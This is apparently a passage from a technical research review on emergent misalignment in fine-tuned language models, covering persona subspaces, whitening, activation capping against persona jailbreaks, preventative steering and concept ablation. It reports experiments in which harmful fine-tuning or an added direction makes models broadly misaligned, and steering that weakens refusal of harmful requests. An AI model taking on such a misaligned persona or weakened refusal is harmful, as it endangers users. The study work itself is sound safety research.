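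The random subspace is also a weak control. It has as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model's activations have a much larger component in the persona subspace, so removing the persona subspace disturbs the model more. A better control would remove a subspace in which the activations have an equally large component, such as one for style. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because the model trained without the persona subspace gave more coherent answers than the ordinary fine-tuned model (96 against 86).

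In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the original model, which had received no harmful training. The dose is a fraction of the typical length of an activation:

| Dose | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

At least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent over this range, and a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5 per cent of answers were coherent. Adding a single direction can therefore produce more broad misbehaviour than the fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning doesn't seem to work through this subspace alone, since removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. Either the trained model has other ways of producing the same behaviour, or removal after training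 is a weaker operation.

### Why blocking the weights had no effect

Gradients determine how training changes each weight. Nadaf filtered the gradients for the matrices that write into the residual stream, so that training could not change what those matrices write along the persona subspace. The model became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

One likely reason is that the matrices already write along the subspace for some inputs. Let $W$ be the original matrix, $\Delta W$ the change that training makes, and $x$ the input, which training in earlier layers changes to $x + \Delta x$. The part of the output that lies in the subspace is then

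$$QQ^\top (W + \Delta W)(x + \Delta x).$$

The filter makes $QQ^\top \Delta W$ zero, but $QQ^\top W \Delta x$ remains. Training can therefore still move the activations along the subspace by changing the inputs to a matrix.

A shared axis in activations therefore does not have to appear in the weight changes. Nadaf's activation and weight experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so each result can be compared only with its own control.

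### Three models that moved the same way

If harmful datasets all push a model along one shared axis, separately trained models should shift in the same direction. Nadaf compared published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on the harmful medical, financial and sports advice. After subtracting a common component, their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are a stricter baseline than random directions because their effects pass through the same network, and so also tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

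*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar overlap in attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. For each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it ranked the heads by how much they contributed to that version's misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions.

Behaviour also carried over between domains. Nadaf measured the increase in the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The increase was 51 on medical questions after training on financial advice, and 11 on financial questions after training on medical advice. The two effects have the same sign, as the spillover formula requires. Their sizes could differ because one edit was larger or one test was more responsive.

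Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. If each example is evidence about the speaker's character, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 13 more than adding together four single-domain adapters did, and this extra was about a tenth of the total rise. But relative to aligned answers, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by about 9 less with the mixture than with the added adapters. After training on the mixture, 26.9 per cent of answers were judged misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single domains, but the difference could be due to chance.

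A more basic limitation of the 0.90 similarity is that the three datasets are very alike, since all contain requests for advice followed by bad answers. The comparison did not include a model trained on insecure code, where broad misbehaviour is most surprising.

### Whitening and directions that only partly overlap

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code as well as on the three kinds of bad advice. For each dataset, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones.

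Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. It also reduced the cosine between the directions from the base and instruct versions of the model from about 0.80 to 0.31.

Whitening rescales a space so that the data vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary along each direction, the whitened cosine between $u$ and $v$ is

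$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}.$$

Suppose activations in a three-dimensional space have a standard deviation of 5 along the first dimension and 1 along the other two. The directions $u = (5, 2, 0)$ and $v = (5, 0, 2)$ have an ordinary cosine of $25/29 \approx 0.86$, mainly because both have a large first coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$, whose cosine is 0.20. Relative to how much activations usually vary, the two directions are mostly different.

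A leading component of ordinary trait vectors may partly reflect the general shape of the model's activations, which matters for any claim about a dominant axis. Whitening guards against this problem, and a covariance-matched baseline would too.

For the four harmful datasets, the whitened cosines were:

| Pair of datasets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
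| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

For comparison, repeated training runs on the same code dataset gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so variation between runs explains little of the gap between datasets.

If we run PCA on four unit vectors with the cosines in the table, PC1 explains about 34 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent for four perpendicular vectors. If every pair instead had the unwhitened cosine of 0.57 between financial and sports advice, PC1 would explain 68 per cent. The same kind of data can therefore appear to have a dominant axis or hardly any shared axis, depending on the measure.

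The right measure depends on the purpose. The ordinary dot product determines how steering changes the readings for other traits, whatever the reason for the overlap. Whitening shows whether the overlap is larger than the model's high-variance directions would produce. Behavioural tests are needed to show which overlaps matter. In the steering experiments on side effects, whitened cosines explained up to about a fifth of the variation.

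Drake and Eberstadt tested this in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misaligned direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce them, although code and medical advice had the largest whitened overlap. The shared component seems too small for one direction to substitute for the other.

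Experiments with sparse autoencoders also suggest that a model can become misaligned in more than one way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with single features. On the same prompt, steering with one feature produced fantasies of being worshipped, another produced moralising about gender roles, and a third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

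### The same data can move a model in opposite directions

Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method decides whether insecure code moves the model towards or away from the misaligned direction. With low-rank adapters, the shift in the instruct model had a cosine of +0.11 with that direction, and 3.4 per cent of answers were misaligned. When training updated all the weights, the cosine was −0.10 and only 0.3 per cent were misaligned. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses an existing bad character as a shortcut. Training on bad medical advice, however, made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned even when it updated all the weights.

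In the same experiment, misalignment was distinct from general drift. Every fine-tuned version of the instruct model moved back towards the base model, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code and with either training method. These shifts had cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from base to instruct. The misaligned direction was almost perpendicular to that one, and only training adapters on insecure code produced a clear shift towards it. Hunter and colleagues saw a similar return towards the base model in trait scores. Such drift can make a chatbot less caring, but it was not enough to cause emergent misalignment in these experiments.

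Pushing a model away from the misaligned direction during training can also make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the direction from the activations of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent, while subtracting random vectors left the rate the same or lower. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates by strengthening the bad character. Such compensation would have brought no benefit under Nadaf's procedure, which set the component along the direction to zero regardless of the weights.

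### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account that doesn't involve a persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that bad behaviour spreads to new questions in proportion to how similar the model's representations of those questions and of the training data were before the harmful training.

To test this, they took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the distance

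$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu),$$

where $h_x$ is the original model's activation at the end of the prompt and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. In the models before fine-tuning it was only −0.07.

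The correlation is probably weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination. The judge's scores also correlated with human scores at only 0.60. Still, the relationship held across many layers and in all 12 combinations.

When the team compared training data with the same content in two formats, code produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than questions and advice. Betley and colleagues had already noticed that models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when asked to format their answers as Python code.

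The format of the training data also affected the directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine between misaligned directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a cosine of 0.46 to the original one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. These results limit what one can infer from Nadaf's figure of 0.90, because all three models in that comparison were trained on advice.

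Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a system prompt that tells the original model to be evil. Across four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but −0.08 with the prompt. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply give the model an evil persona. However, under the prompt, the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where fine-tuning gave nearly the same value of −0.65.

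A prompt's distance from the training data helps to explain where bad behaviour appears, but not why it is bad. Good and bad medical advice can answer the same questions, so the training prompts would be equally close to any new prompt. Yet when Drake and Eberstadt trained on good advice, only about 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. A shared direction could explain why training on harmful medical advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects. A model might move further along that direction when a prompt resembles the training data.

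The two accounts lead to different predictions for insecure code. Nadaf derived the persona subspace partly from prompts about code, but removed it only during training on financial and sports advice. If removing it also prevented misalignment from training on insecure code, the subspace would be common to advice and code. If it didn't, that would support the data-similarity account.

### Relation to assistant-likeness and valence

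Nadaf compared the persona subspace with the Assistant Axis and reports a mean cosine of 0.565 over three layers. Some overlap is expected, because the prompts contrast a harmful speaker with a cautious, helpful one, and the second description fits a typical chatbot. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning suppressed features of assistant identity in all four models they tested.

Nadaf also removed the part along the assistant direction from the persona subspace and repeated the training experiment, blocking only the rest. The rate of misaligned answers was again 0.0 per cent, so the overlap does not explain the main result. A shift away from the assistant's end of the axis may accompany emergent misalignment, but blocking the rest of the subspace was enough to prevent it.

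It is unclear whether anyone has measured the same overlap for a valence axis. The nearest evidence is a control by Drake and Eberstadt, who took a misaligned direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its early training. This made 3.55 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 0.38 per cent for a sentiment direction of the same length and 0.90 per cent for a random direction. The misaligned direction therefore does more than make text sound positive or negative. But sentiment is closer to pleasantness than to moral goodness. The persona subspace could still be largely a moral valence axis, because the prompts that define it contrast a harmful speaker with a helpful one.

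## Removing the shared part of an edit, or holding it fixed

When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, the model did not become broadly misaligned, but it didn't learn to give reckless financial advice either. A developer who wants to change one trait and leave the others alone faces the same problem. They could subtract the shared axes from a trait vector before steering, hold the model's position on a shared axis fixed while the model runs, or intervene during fine-tuning. Trying these remedies also tests the shared-axis account. If side effects come mainly from movement along a few shared axes, blocking that movement should remove most of them and leave much of the intended change.

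### Subtracting the shared axes from a trait vector

With shared axes $u_1, \dots, u_K$, the subtraction is

$$v_A' = v_A - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_A \cdot u_k)\, u_k.$$

The result is the trait-specific remainder. In the earlier worked example, steering with it removed most of the spillover.

In November 2025, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reported that the stricter version mentioned earlier, making all the Big Five vectors perpendicular to one another, weakened steering. The paper gives no figures for the loss.

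The cosines between the original vectors suggest why. Neuroticism has a negative cosine with each of the other four traits. If we reverse its vector, all ten cosines are positive, from 0.04 to 0.68, the pattern that Musek's general factor describes in people. We can then take the average of the five vectors as a shared axis. It carries 52 per cent of their squared length, and subtracting it would weaken every trait:

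| Trait | Loading on the common axis | Share of its own reading left |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.81 | 34% |
| Openness | 0.80 | 36% |
| Agreeableness | 0.70 | 51% |
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 54% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.59 | 65% |

These figures are calculated from the published cosines, and they probably overstate the loss, because the axis comes from the same five traits. By these figures, restoring the full reading for openness would take a push 1.67 times as long as the original. The team had already chosen the highest strength at which a judge model still rated the answers at least 3.5 out of 5 for fluency, so it had little room to push harder. The team's explanation is that vectors without their shared part point away from the activations the model normally produces, and the model then responds poorly to them.

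Strict orthogonalisation is also a poor test of the shared-axis account, because it removes all overlap between two traits, including overlap that no third trait shares. In the end, the team orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Only extraversion and openness (0.682) meet that threshold, though agreeableness and neuroticism (−0.554) would too if the rule ignored signs. Most of the shared axis therefore stays in the vectors.

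*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* reduces interference without an explicit subtraction. It finds each trait direction by training a linear probe to tell high from low examples of the trait. Before training the second probe, it shifts some of the activations along the first trait's vector by random amounts. These shifts carry no information about the second trait, so the probe learns to rely less on that direction. The third probe is trained on activations shifted along both earlier vectors, and so on. The resulting vectors steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism at once, while separately trained vectors made the model incoherent. However, the answers were at most 20 tokens long. The order of training also matters. The first vector keeps everything it shares with the others, so using it alone should have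 the same side effects as using a vector trained without this method.

### When the shared part belongs to the trait

Researchers who subtract the shared part of a trait vector assume that it can be separated from the trait. If they subtract a valence axis from a vector for cruelty, the remainder is whatever distinguishes cruelty from other vices. That may be close attention to other people's pain, which a good nurse also has. If steering with the remainder no longer makes the model dishonest or lazy, but no longer makes it seem cruel either, the subtraction has removed the intended effect along with the side effects.

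One can test whether general badness is separable from cruelty by increasing the strength of the remainder until the cruelty score matches that of the original edit. If the answers are then no more dishonest than before the edit, the two were separable. If no strength produces cruel answers, the shared part may belong to the model's representation of cruelty. But the remainder may also lie along directions that have little effect on behaviour at that layer, so one failed attempt would not be conclusive.

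For some edits, whether two traits can be separated matters in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were more likely to agree with false beliefs. A person can be warm and still correct a friend, but a model may have learned warmth from text in which kind speakers seldom contradict anyone.

Yap's five agentic vectors were almost perpendicular to begin with, so orthogonalising them would have done little to stop them all from making the agent more autonomous. If one could remove the readiness to act that they share, the tool-use vector might make the agent prefer web searches without stopping it from asking the user before it acts.

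### Holding the model's place on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* introduces activation capping, which leaves the trait vector alone and limits where the model's activations can go. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum. It replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to unit length, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto it and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed.

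Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\tau = 3$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, which is 1 below the minimum, so the formula adds $v$ once and gives $(2.6, 1.8)$, whose projection is exactly 3. The component perpendicular to $v$ has length 1 before and after. An activation of $(5, 5)$ has a projection of 7, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

The team set $\tau$ from the projections of 912,000 answers, which the models gave as themselves and in other roles. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th best balanced safety and ability. The average default answer also lies near the 25th percentile, which is surprising for a persona at the extreme assistant end of PC1, unless the team counted percentiles from that end. The direction of counting affects how often the cap acts, since a 25th percentile counted the usual way, from the lowest value, would leave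 three quarters of those answers unchanged.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the team capped several adjacent layers at every token. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent. The team found no loss of performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But it had chosen the settings partly for their results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

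If the starting rates were those of the earlier steering experiment, a 60 per cent fall would still leave about 26 to 35 per cent of answers harmful, far more than when the prompt contains no persona. Either capping those layers fails to keep the model in character, or much of the harm does not depend on the model's position on the axis.

These experiments concerned jailbreaks and conversations that led the model out of character. They did not apply capping while editing an individual trait, and no published study appears to have done so. The closest is *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, which used Assistant Axis capping in a study that included fine-tuned models. The team did not check that the projections stayed above the minimum, so it warns that finding no effect would count against its procedure but would not show that the axis has no causal role.

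A direct test would need four versions of the model: with and without the trait edit, and with and without the constraint on the axis. The constraint alone changes behaviour, so a researcher has to subtract its effect. Let $B$ be the score for an untargeted trait. The two spillovers to compare are

$$S_{\text{free}} = B_{\text{edit}} - B_{\text{original}}, \qquad S_{\text{held}} = B_{\text{edit, held}} - B_{\text{held}}.$$

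If $S_{\text{held}}$ is much smaller than $S_{\text{free}}$ for most untargeted traits, and the target trait changes as much as before, then most of the spillover comes from movement along the shared axis. The constraint has to apply at or after the edited layer, because later layers can otherwise reintroduce that movement.

Capping only partly suits this test, because it doesn't stop an edit from pushing the model further towards the assistant. Mean-projection replacement, which *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* also used, blocks movement in both directions by setting the projection to the original model's average. But it also removes the ordinary variation between answers, such as the difference between a reply about code and one to someone in distress. A gentler option would be to subtract only the average shift the edit causes.

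The minimum also has to suit the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that minimums set from English answers did not transfer to other languages. If a language's default answers already lie below the English minimum, capping changes the model even when it is still in character.

### Supplying a trait during training

Anthropic's persona-vector work includes preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine.

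A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of $\delta$ along the trait vector $v$, plus some other change $e$. If the developer adds $c\,v$ at every step, the weights only have to supply

$$(\delta - c)\,v + e.$$

This is also the shift that remains after the developer removes the vector. When $c = \delta$, the weights have learned no shift along $v$. When Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted a misaligned direction during training, misalignment rose, as this calculation would predict.

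Anthropic tested preventative steering on datasets that made models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. One dataset, which contained only mathematics problems with wrong answers, increased all three traits. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the unwanted changes but lowered general ability. Preventative steering limited the changes with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of knowledge.

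MMLU can't show whether the method changes other traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal of harmful requests in three models fine-tuned on data that encouraged hallucination. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The last column gives each model's hallucination score at full steering strength. These scores started between 89 and 100 per cent.

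| Model | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination vector affects refusal more than it affects hallucination. Part of the gap may come from measuring both effects in percentage points. If the larger Qwen model's hallucination score started at 99 per cent, its fall to 70 per cent is a change of 3.7 on the logit scale, compared with 5.0 for harmful answers.

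The link between making things up and refusing less may come from how researchers build the vector. They contrast a model that makes things up, and so answers every question, with one that sometimes says it can't answer. The resulting vector probably includes some willingness to answer anything, which would also weaken refusal. This overlap between two traits would explain the result without an axis that many traits share.

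The side effects were smaller and less consistent when the data and vectors were for sycophancy. In Llama, preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 27.9 per cent, but harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. On XSTest, another safety test, compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In the larger Qwen model, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench ended at its starting value, while unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

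The team had no condition with a random vector, so it can't distinguish the effect of the hallucination vector from the effect of disturbing training in any direction. One could also test the shared-axis account by adding a shared axis during training instead of the full trait vector. If that prevented most of the side effects but the model still learned the target trait, the side effects would be separable from the trait.

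### Removing a concept during training

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The developer first finds a subspace that represents an unwanted concept. During training, the developer projects the activations away from that subspace, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace, and also filters the gradients, so training does not push the weights toward using the concept. After training, the developer turns the projection off.

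CAFT and preventative steering both reduce the pressure to learn the unwanted trait. Preventative steering supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. CAFT makes the concept behind the trait unavailable, so the model has to fit the data without it. If the wanted behaviour also depends on that concept, the model may fail to learn the behaviour, as happened in Nadaf's experiment.

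*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on nine datasets designed to expose this failure. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn French but not misbehaviour. A method that stops the model from learning would score badly. So would one that confines everything the model learns to the training topic, because the team tested both traits on unrelated questions.

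For a given reduction in the unwanted trait, preventative steering kept more of the wanted trait than CAFT did on average, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied greatly between datasets. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also tended to lose more of the wanted one. French has no obvious connection with bad character, so this trade-off probably reflects weaker learning in general more than a shared persona axis.

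A related method replaces the vector with a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals, but without that prompt it still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

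A trait that seems absent after such training may still appear in some contexts. Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the original instruction could bring the unwanted trait back, even a prompt telling the model that it was *not* evil. In their own method, they train a low-rank adapter on the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning, and then remove it. The basic form of this method left no such triggers that they could detect, but it kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering did. Tests for spillover after training should therefore measure the untargeted traits under several prompts, including some close to those used in training.

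### Controls for a convincing test

A removal test has to compare edits with the same effect on the target trait. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave chatbots personas that were low or high in one trait. To adjust for differences in the effect on that target trait, it divided the change in each of the other five traits by the change in the target. It then compared these ratios with the corresponding relationships in 25,914 people.

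For GPT-4o-mini, the profile of side effects had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the human profile when the persona was low in the target trait, but −0.29 when the persona was high in it. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar decline. If shared axes caused the side effects, low and high personas should have the same profile after the division. Chatbots already score high on many desirable traits, which may distort the results for personas high in the target trait, but the asymmetry is still evidence against a simple version of the shared-axis account for prompting.

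Dividing side effects by the main effect assumes that the two grow in proportion, and Luo and colleagues' steering results make that doubtful. Adjusting the strength until the target scores match is safer, when it is possible. Tang and colleagues could not match preventative steering with ordinary steering because they applied preventative steering to fine-tuned models and ordinary steering to the original ones, and the two groups' trait scores never overlapped.

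The test also needs a random subspace with as many dimensions as the removed one. On its own, this control is too easy to beat. Three random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions contain on average 0.08 per cent of a trait vector's squared length, so removing them changes almost nothing. A stricter control removes as much of the trait vector as the shared axis does. If trait A has a loading of $a$ on the shared axis, the researcher can build the direction

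$$w = a\,v_A + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\; z,$$

where $z$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v_A$. Subtracting the component along $w$ leaves A with $1 - a^2$ of its own reading, exactly as subtracting the shared axis does. The overlap with any other trait shrinks by about the same factor. When the researcher increases the strength to restore A, the spillover therefore returns to nearly its original size. In the earlier example, with $a = 0.6$, this control would give a spillover of about 0.37, against 0.11 after removing the real shared axis. Both edits would also need a push of the same length, 1.25 times the original, so they should disturb the model to a similar degree.

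When the intervention acts on activations instead of a trait vector, the random subspace should contain as much of the activations' variation as the real one. Later processing can accidentally undo such matching. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* matched the lengths of its control vectors, but a later step rescaled every vector to length 1, so the team does not claim that the disturbances were equal. Riché and colleagues tested a random adapter of the same size as their trained one, and the results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested an adapter trained on an unrelated trait, which had effects that the random adapter did not reveal. It suppressed the unwanted trait in several of the datasets, though less than the right adapter did, and tended to weaken the wanted trait too.

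The researcher should also check that the answers remain fluent, because a model that writes nonsense may appear to have lost its side effects. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* rejects any steering strength that raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, by 50 per cent or more. This check matters most after the shared part has been subtracted, because the rest of the edit must then be applied more strongly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary steering against hallucination reduced Llama's coherence to 40 per cent at the highest strength. A low hallucination score at that point is weak evidence that the model has become more honest.
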